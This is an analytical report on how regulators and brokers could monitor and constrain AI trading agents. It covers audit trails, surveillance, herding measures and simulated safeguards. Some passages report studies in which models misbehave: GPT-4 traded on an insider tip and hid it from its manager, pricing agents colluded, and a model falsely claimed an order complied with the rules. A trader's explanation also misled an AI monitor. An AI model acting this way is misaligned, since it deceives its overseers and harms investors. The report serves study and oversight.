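The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Before an order goes out, the broker's own systems must reject it if it exceeds a credit or capital limit, falls outside set price or size limits, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must also limit access to authorised users and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

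These checks would stop an agent from buying a million shares instead of a thousand, but not from buying a thousand because of a false post. When Robinhood passes a customer's order to a trading firm, that firm applies the checks if it sends the order on to an exchange. The firm receives the order without the text the agent read.

In the EU, a technical standard called RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test an algorithm before using it and after substantial changes, limit its orders, monitor it in real time, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Reports to regulators also include a code identifying the algorithm that made the investment decision. The firm assigns this code, and it may stay the same when a supplier updates the underlying model or someone rewrites the prompt.

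The EU's markets regulator said in a February 2026 briefing that a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it obtains from others, according to Ren and colleagues. But a retail customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is not an investment firm, so the testing duties don't apply to the customer. The broker still has to watch for manipulation in its clients' trading.

### What the audit trail records

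After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators found that they couldn't fully reconstruct the day's orders from existing records. This led to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and listed options across all US markets. It still doesn't cover futures, including the E-mini contract in which the crash began, or cryptocurrency tokens that trade outside the securities markets.

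The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the consolidated audit trail (CAT) links reports from brokers and exchanges into one history per order. They report when an order originates, where they route it, and each change, cancellation and execution. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. An identifier also lets regulators follow one customer's trades across brokers, but the CAT has not had to collect names or other customer details since January 2026. To get those details, regulators ask the broker directly or use an older system called electronic blue sheets, which covers only completed trades.

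An investigator looking into ROAR could use the CAT to find an account that bought before a surge and sold into it. A blue-sheet request would give the account holder's name, address and employer. The investigator would then have to match the trades to posts on other platforms, ask the agent's owner for its instructions, and ask the model's supplier for any logs that still exist. The CAT itself would not show that an agent had placed the orders because of a particular post.

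| System | What it records | Model and prompt | What the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 checks | Orders measured against limits on credit, price and size | No | No |
| RTS 6 and EU trade reports | Tests, changes, alerts and a code for the algorithm | Partly, for professional firms | Not required |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The history of each order | No | No |
| Electronic blue sheets | Completed trades and the customer's identity | No | No |
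| Reports of suspicious orders | The orders and the reason for suspicion | Only if the firm finds out | Only if the firm finds out |
| Message monitoring | Business messages of a firm's staff | Only if the firm keeps prompts as messages | Only if it arrived in a monitored message |

The SEC proposed in November 2026 to take over the CAT from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator. Firms would still report "substantially the same trade data", according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the change alone would not add any information about agents.

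### Pattern alerts and message monitoring

Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues and firms that arrange or execute trades to have systems to detect suspected manipulation, and to report it without delay. The duty covers orders as well as trades, including cancelled ones. In the US, FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulator, uses Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) data to look for spoofing, insider trading and manipulation across related products. It told the SEC that no single market could provide the necessary audit trail.

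Most alerts look for a known sequence of actions. A spoofing alert might flag an account that offers far more shares than usual, buys a few on the other side of the market, and cancels the offers within seconds. A slow LLM agent that cancels after four minutes could fall outside the alert's time limit. Alerts that judge each order separately have the same weakness that let GoldenWhale sell its tokens on the sixth attempt.

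A surveillance system needs data on messages as well as trades to raise an alert for a pump-and-dump. The Market Abuse Regulation's list of warning signs includes trading by someone just before or after they, or someone linked to them, spread false information. Brokers review their employees' business emails and chats, but posts on AI-Trader come from customers' agents and appear on another company's site. A broker could search for these posts but may not know which customer owns which public account.

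Regulators have begun to use AI to monitor exposures and communication, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, December 4, 2026). A test of current models suggests that such tools will need careful checking. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 900 synthetic surveillance cases covering five kinds of abuse, including spoofing and pump-and-dump. In each case, the model saw a marked record with up to four records on either side and had to decide whether the marked record was part of the abuse.

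All four models recognised a case in which a trader cancelled seven large orders and completed only two tiny ones. In another case, one trader repeatedly bought and sold 300 shares, but the marked record was a different trader's purchase of 29 shares. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek wrongly flagged that purchase.

In the original data, some traders' names gave away their roles. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with neutral names, the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abuses found, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Real accounts don't have such revealing names, so the scores with neutral names are the relevant ones. Given the same evidence, a conventional classifier trained on similar cases did better than the language models. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the synthetic cases followed templates that it could learn,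 and some templates depended on facts the monitors couldn't see.

The same researchers tested whether a trader's explanation could mislead a monitor. An older DeepSeek model, trading under simulated Chinese rules, noted that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit. It then submitted a sale at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. The simulated exchange rejected the order. When Claude Fable reviewed similar orders, it was more likely to approve those the exchange had rejected if it could read the trader's reasons. Explicitly telling it to check the rules reduced the error. An AI monitor should therefore check an order against the rules before it reads the trading agent's explanation.

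### Reconstructing one decision

Ren and colleagues reviewed what studies of trading agents record, and used an invented case to show why order records alone may not explain a loss. On day 1, an agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia. It stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review. The order records show two ordinary purchases. To find the cause, the reviewer needs to know that the headline entered the agent's memory and that both orders relied on it.

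A full reconstruction requires the inputs with their times, the agent's stated reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human approval. No study in the survey recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. The studies used research systems, so brokers may keep better records privately, but the survey found no supervisory text that prescribes a format for such records.

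The agent's own explanation can't fill the gap. In one experiment that the survey describes, GPT-4 worked as a trader under pressure and received an insider tip. It acted on the tip in most runs and usually hid this from its manager. In another experiment, the pricing model that colluded most stated its cooperative aim openly, while the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price. A regulator that searched agents' reasoning for the word "collude" would therefore miss some of the harm.

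Rerunning a decision once may not show what caused it, because agents don't always decide the same way twice. In a test of financial agents, the most capable models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If the Nvidia agent doesn't buy when a reviewer removes the headline, the cause may be chance. To tell whether the headline mattered, the reviewer would need many runs with it and many without it, on the same version of the model.

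Existing record-keeping rules weren't written for AI trading agents. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that prevents or reveals tampering, but the rule doesn't settle whether a prompt or a retrieved post counts as a record. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading. US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new guidance excludes agentic AI.

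### Why no single firm can see herding

Even perfect records at one broker wouldn't show whether agents across the market are herding. By July 2026, customers could also trade through agents at Public, SoFi and Coinbase, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Each broker sees its own customers' orders. A model's supplier sees prompts and answers from customers of many brokers, but it may not see the resulting trades and can't see its competitors' users. AI-Trader sees posts and copied signals. Regulators see orders from every broker, but the CAT's order histories don't show which accounts belong to agents or which model each one uses.

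The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny herding measure shows how herding can go unnoticed when each broker sees only its own records. It compares the proportion of a share's traders who bought with the average across all shares, then subtracts the gap expected by chance. Suppose 200 agents trade ROAR in a day, 20 at each of ten brokers, and 12 of the 20 buy at every broker. If the average proportion is 0.50, each broker finds a gap of 0.10. Chance would produce a gap of about 0.088 among 20 independent traders, so the measure is only 0.012, which gives the broker no reason to worry. When the records are pooled, 120 of 200 agents bought and the gap is still 0.10, but the gap expected by chance falls to 0.028. The measure is then 0.072, six times as large. For comparison, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found an average of 0.027 when they applied the measure to 769 US pension funds in 1992.

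A large broker could improve its estimate by averaging over thousands of stocks, but it would learn only about its own customers. Regulators can see trades across brokers, but because every purchase is also someone else's sale, the measure is informative only for a particular group of traders, and regulators would first have to identify the agents. Identifying them is feasible at Robinhood, where agents trade from separate accounts. The SEC could ask each broker for a list of such accounts and match it to the CAT's customer identifiers.

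The November 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure, or correlations between positions, to live agents. They suggest starting with public contests in which agents trade cryptocurrency with real money, because anyone can verify the trades. The Bank of England is using simulation to study the question. In April 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that it was working with regulators abroad to study when AI agents might herd during market stress.

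### The letter from House Democrats

On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading, covering many of the gaps above (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses an outside agent. According to Finder, Robinhood describes connected agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit.

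The members asked in question 11 whether the SEC has evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or objectives will herd or contribute to manipulation. Question 12 concerns agents that act on manipulated information, hidden instructions or social media rumours. The members also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive technology, which it had withdrawn in 2025.

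They asked for written answers by July 31. Two weeks after that deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response, and there appears to have been none since.

FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* summarises earlier remarks in which Atkins argued that AI doesn't need an entirely new set of rules, though errors and bad actors could now spread through the financial system much faster. He told firms to expect scrutiny of how they govern and explain their models. That scrutiny would help with an agent that learned to promote its holdings, because the firm would have to show how it had tested the agent. It would do little to answer question 11, since each firm could explain its own model well while all their agents bought the same shares.

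## Measures that reduce the risk

Manipulation law mostly punishes people for schemes they have already carried out, and it can do little when many agents misread the same filing. Other measures could act earlier by changing what agents read, how they decide or how they trade, or by giving supervisors more power to stop them.

| Acts on | Measure | Mechanism it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
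| What agents read | Source checks | False news, double counting | Slower reaction to true news |
| What agents read | Labels on machine-written posts | Loops between posts and prices | Dishonest authors leave them out |
| What agents read | Disclosure of positions | Pump-and-dump | Cartels can spot cheating more easily |
| How agents decide | A wider variety of models | Errors of a single supplier | Some customers get a weaker model |
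| How agents decide | Tests of whole populations | Herding, mass selling, learned collusion | New tests after every update |
| How agents trade | Staggered orders | Mass selling | Slower exit, slower price correction |
| How agents trade | Varied risk limits | Mass selling | Similar clients get different protection |
| What supervisors can stop | Caps and halts | Mass selling | False alarms, fewer buyers |
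| What supervisors can stop | Rules that don't require intent | Learned manipulation and collusion | Penalties for merely inept trading |

### What agents read

A source check requires a second report before an agent trades on the first. In the simulated crash described earlier, the check stopped agents from selling on a fake headline but not from selling because the price had fallen. It also has to count articles with the same origin as one source. If every post on a platform carried the identifiers of the posts and documents behind it, an agent's harness could trace six posts about ROAR's lost customer to one report and show the model a single item. Authors could omit the identifiers, so the harness would have to count all posts without them as one source at most.

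True news also begins with one report, so waiting for confirmation can lose money. If ROAR's value has dropped from $50 to $46, an agent that waits ten minutes will probably sell closer to $46. A broker could reduce this loss by letting agents trade a small part of the order immediately and the rest after confirmation.

Labelling commentary as machine-written reduces the risk less. In the conformity experiments described earlier, models gave an adviser the same weight whether the prompt called it a human or an AI. Such a label also does not show whether the author knew anything new. A label stating what a post is based on would be more useful, because a harness estimating value could then ignore posts that only explain a price rise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine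 and colleagues proposed labels that show where financial products use AI. Those labels would inform customers but would not help an agent judge a post.

Platforms could address pump-and-dump schemes directly by disclosing authors' positions. A platform with access to an author's brokerage account could automatically attach the holding to each post, so readers would see that the agent praising ROAR bought 10,000 shares yesterday. Nobody appears to have tested whether trading agents would discount the praise, and some might treat the purchase as a further reason to buy. Detailed disclosure would also help a cartel, since the agents Tran and Yu told to punish cheating did so only when they could see each other's orders. A platform could limit this harm by stating that the author owns the stock without giving the price or time of each trade.

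### A model of automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compared measures that act on agents' decisions and trades in a single simulated market of 20 large US companies, with returns drawn from 1990 to 2022. Each agent manages the savings of many clients and goes through the same steps under fixed rules. The agents are not language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views from measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues.

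1. It forms a view of each share's likely return. One part of the view is common to all models, another to all agents from the same supplier, and a third is specific to the client. The agent also expects recent trends to continue.
2. If the client starts a conversation, the agent adjusts the target portfolio to fit its view. The chance of a conversation is 25% after the index moves by one standard deviation and 70% after it moves by four.
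3. An automatic risk check runs every day, with or without a conversation. Half the agents have a volatility target. Suppose a client normally keeps 60% in shares, with a target of 12%. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 18%, the agent cuts the shares to 60% × 12/18 = 40%. In addition, 30% of agents halve their shares once the client has lost 15% from the peak.
4. The agent makes all the necessary trades the same day.

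Kohli found that when agents managed 1% of the market, their trades alone lowered the index by more than 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That threshold rose to 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as when advisers with the same views reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates. Yet the index's ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

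The scale is hypothetical. Five percent of the US stock market is over $3 trillion, more than ten thousand times the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts.

### The synchronised-liquidation multiplier

Selling by risk rules lowers prices, which can trigger the rules again. If price impact is proportional to order size, Kohli shows that

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ), with κ = π × ε × α × λ / D

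Here α is the agents' share of the market, π is the fraction of their money that follows a risk rule, and ε is the percentage of that money they sell for each 1% fall in price. Price impact λ divided by market depth D is the percentage the price falls when agents sell 1% of the market. The formula has the same form as the commentary multiplier, 1/(1 − r), with κ in place of r.

To see where ε comes from, suppose a rule keeps shares at four times the client's cushion, which is the client's wealth above a guaranteed minimum. Shares now make up half the client's wealth. A 1% fall in prices costs the client 0.5% of that wealth, so the target for shares drops by 4 × 0.5% = 2% of wealth. The fall has already reduced the holding by 0.5% of wealth, so the agent sells the remaining 1.5%, and ε = 1.5.

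If agents manage 10% of the market, 80% of their money follows this rule, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%, then κ = 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.24. An initial price fall of 5% grows to 5%/0.76 ≈ 6.6%. If agents managed about 42% of the market, κ would reach 1 and the selling would no longer die out.

The multiplier mattered little in the full simulation, where price impact grows with the square root of unabsorbed orders. Doubling those orders raises the impact by only 41%. Even when Kohli made impact proportional to those orders, gave every agent a risk rule and raised the agents' share to 20%, the estimated κ was just 0.06. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from agents reacting to the same market volatility at the same time, and much less from agents reacting to one another's sales.

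### Why limits on automation worked and varied views did not

Kohli tested each measure with the same returns, clients and views as the baseline, in which agents managed 5% of the market. The second column gives the change in the extreme fall, with its 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the change in clients' risk-adjusted return, in percentage points a year.

| Measure | Extreme fall | Clients' return |
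|---|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| Views depend more on the client | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each view | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
| Varied risk limits | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' total trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| Staggering, varied limits and cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

The agents' views mostly led them to move money between shares. An agent that prefers ROAR to another company sells the other company's shares to buy ROAR, so the index barely moves even if every agent agrees. The risk checks, by contrast, made many agents reduce all their holdings at the same time. Varying the limits made some agents sell earlier than others, and staggering the sales gave buyers time to arrive.

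Which measure works better depends on the rule that makes the agents sell. When every agent had a volatility target, varied limits reduced the extreme fall by 65%, and staggering reduced it by 19%. When every agent cut its shares after a loss, staggering reduced the fall by 34%, while varied limits had no clear effect.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points when the three measures were combined, though the 2.5 figure is very uncertain. In the 2008 replay, they made the lowest point slightly less severe because they sold early and had begun to buy back before prices reached it.

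Clients may not adopt these measures voluntarily. If everyone else spreads sales over five days, a client who sells on the first day gets a better price, so a broker that offers immediate execution could attract customers from one that doesn't. Varied limits also make two clients with the same risk tolerance sell at different times, which an adviser might struggle to justify to the one who lost more.

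### Where model concentration matters

The finding that varied views don't help depends on how agents' views affect their trades in the model. In Wang and Saxena's main experiments, agents responded to one report by selling everything they had. If agents did that across many companies, shared views would move the index too.

Kohli tested something close to this by making agents falsely pessimistic for five days. When the error affected every supplier's model, the agents pushed the index down 1.22% with current market shares and 1.28% with ten equal suppliers, so a variety of suppliers gave no protection. When it affected only one supplier, the index fell 1.05% if that supplier served 80% of agents, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. Variety therefore limits the damage from one compromised or faulty model. The 80% figure is close to the leading chatbot's share of worldwide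 use in September 2026, though brokers' agents may be divided differently among suppliers. When the error affected all suppliers, the combined trading measures reduced the fall to 0.64%.

Concentration should also matter for individual shares, because agents with the same views crowd into the same companies. Kohli concludes that a variety of models helps here, but the measured effect was small. Ten equal suppliers reduced extreme price moves between shares by 1% (±3), or by 5% (±3) when agents acted more strongly on their views. Making views depend more on the client reduced these moves by 10% and 15% respectively.

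Kohli's formula for a very large population shows why adding suppliers helps so little:

effective number of independent agents = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ) × H)]

Here h is the fraction of a view's variance that is specific to the client, ρₓ is the fraction of the remaining variance that all models share, and H is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. With h = 0.4, ρₓ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, millions of agents are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Ten equal suppliers would raise this to 3.1, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 3.5, because of the variance floor explained earlier. Kohli also cites a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. If ρₓ were that high, even an unlimited number of suppliers would give the equivalent of only 2.1 independent agents.

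Using models from more suppliers also does little when a filing misleads every model. Giving agents different documents or facts about the client would probably do more to make their decisions independent than having a different model read the same page.

### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

No broker can see herding across the whole market, and brokers are unlikely to share their clients' trades. Kohli shows that a supervisor could measure the correlation between trades from totals alone.

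Each broker scales every agent's daily net purchases so that they average zero and have a variance of 1, then adds them up. If S is the sum over all N agents at all brokers and ρ is the average correlation between two agents, then

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ, and effective number = N² / average of S²

For 1,000 independent agents, S² averages 1,000 and the effective number of agents is 1,000. With ρ = 0.5, S² averages 500,500 and the effective number falls to 2.0.

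Brokers can use secure aggregation to compute S without revealing their own sums. Suppose three brokers have sums of 120, −40 and 65. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one broker adds and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 37, 208 and 512, the brokers might report 365, 435 and −655. These figures reveal nothing individually, but they add up to the true total of 145. The system then adds random noise to the total, so that nobody can work out whether a particular client traded. The supervisor knows the variance of the noise and subtracts it from the average of S².

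With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the added noise changed the estimate by only 0.2% in a typical run. Ordinary chance matters far more, since a year of daily totals gives a standard error of about 9% by Kohli's formula.

However, correlation alone would be a poor warning of a crash. Across simulated economies, it explained about 1% of the variation in later extreme falls, and supplier concentration explained none. An index based on price impact, market volatility and the variability of agents' total orders explained 56%. The same model generated the data for both the index and the test, so the index would probably explain less in a real market. The result still suggests that supervisors should collect data on agents' total orders before they measure supplier concentration.

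### Tests of agents as a population

A broker that tests each agent separately can miss what many of them do together. For example, an ordinary stop-loss would pass a test on one account, despite the crashes it caused in the simulation described earlier. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the Deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, recommended that firms test trading algorithms in simulated markets with many agents. Hall also recommended tight stop-loss limits, but such a test might well have shown that these are dangerous if they sell automatically.

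Such tests need not take much computation, since Wang and Saxena simulated hundreds of agents from a small set of stored answers. A broker could use the same method to measure what fraction of its agents would sell ROAR within five minutes of an unconfirmed report. The test would need several wordings of each story, since Li and Bandyopadhyay found that wording changed which models traded. It could also include agents with different holdings, to check whether they have learned to promote what they hold. To check whether agents punish cheating, the test could force one of them to cheat.

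A test run by one broker leaves out other brokers' agents, so a supervisor would have to supply common scenarios or run some tests itself. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank of England was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. An agent that passes a test could still behave badly in a live market, especially if its model recognises the test scenario or the supplier updates the model afterwards.

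### What supervisors could stop

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave that speech at a European Central Bank conference on June 30. She doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do, and raised two further safeguards as questions for research: whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models cause a collapse. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules, after years of the Bank considering existing rules sufficient.

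Instructions can change how agents affect prices, as Ouyang and Sui found when they told agents to rely on fundamental value. It is harder to give an agent a public goal that conflicts with its owner's interest. An agent told not to sell into a falling market protects other investors at its owner's expense, and the owner could switch to an agent without that instruction.

A market-wide switch avoids this problem because everyone has to stop, but exchanges would need to know which orders come from agents. Stopping the agents would also remove any that were buying or making markets. Kohli's cap is milder, limiting agents' total orders in a share to 10% of its normal daily volume once they exceed 20%. Used alone, the cap was active on 14.6% of days, which is far too often for an emergency measure. When agents also staggered their trades and had varied limits, it was active on only 0.7%. Noise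 added to the totals for privacy also caused false alarms. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap on a further 23% of days, but with a million clients it triggered the cap on no extra days.

The Bank of England's concern has grown quickly. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that AI posed no systemic risk at present, and that the Bank would usually raise any concerns with the firms first (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In March 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee reached the same judgement about current use but warned that the risk could rise rapidly (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By November Hall was warning in a speech that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Bank of England, *Principals and Agents*;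 Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues also proposed stronger circuit breakers, changes to market-abuse rules, and requirements that the suppliers and users of AI bear some of the losses it causes. This liability would give suppliers a reason to test their models, but it would be hard to apply to herding, because a court would have to divide the loss among suppliers whose agents each placed a small part of the orders.

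### Rules that don't depend on intent

Goldstein explains that regulators have required evidence of communication or intent because they assumed people would find it hard to keep up collusion without talking to each other. Learning programs can reach the same outcome without communicating, which removes the reason for the requirement. Goldstein considers the case for change even stronger for the pump-and-dump trading that planning programs learned, because it destabilises prices as well as making them less informative.

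Goldstein does not specify what should replace the requirement. A rule based on profits would also catch programs that had only learned badly, and one based on order sizes would be hard to apply to informed traders. In the Kyle market, a court would have to decide that an agent should have bought 707 shares and not 530, and the right number depends on the amount of noise trading and on price impact.

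A duty to test would be easier to enforce. Before releasing an agent, a firm would have to check whether the agent punishes rivals that trade more aggressively and whether its posts change with its holdings. The firm would be liable if it skipped the tests or ignored the results, regardless of intent. The duty would therefore cover Byrd's trading program, whose developer never asked for manipulation. But it would burden small developers more than large ones. A hobbyist who writes a prompt for one account could hardly run such tests, so the duty would have to fall on whoever sells the agent or connects it to the market.

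### The cost to price accuracy

Agents sometimes sell together because they are reacting to bad news that is true. Suppose the value of a ROAR share drops from $50 to $48, and each 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 20 cents. If agents sell 10,000 shares at once, the price reaches $48 that day. If they spread the sales evenly over five days, the price is $49.60 after the first day, and anyone who buys then pays $1.60 too much. Other investors could close the gap sooner, but only if they understand the news as well as the agents do.

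Kohli's simulation cannot measure this drawback. Its agents have no information about fundamental value, so every price change they cause counts as an error, and slowing them down can only help. In Ross and colleagues' markets, agents brought prices closer to value when their information was good, an effect the simulation leaves out. With all three measures, Kohli's estimates of the change in clients' returns ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, depending on the assumptions, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

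When Wang and Saxena tested true bad news with halts and loss limits in place, the price still settled close to its new value. But their value traders knew the new value immediately. In a thinly traded share that few people follow, the agents may be the only traders who have read the filing, so the same measures that prevent a crash could also leave the price wrong for the longest time.
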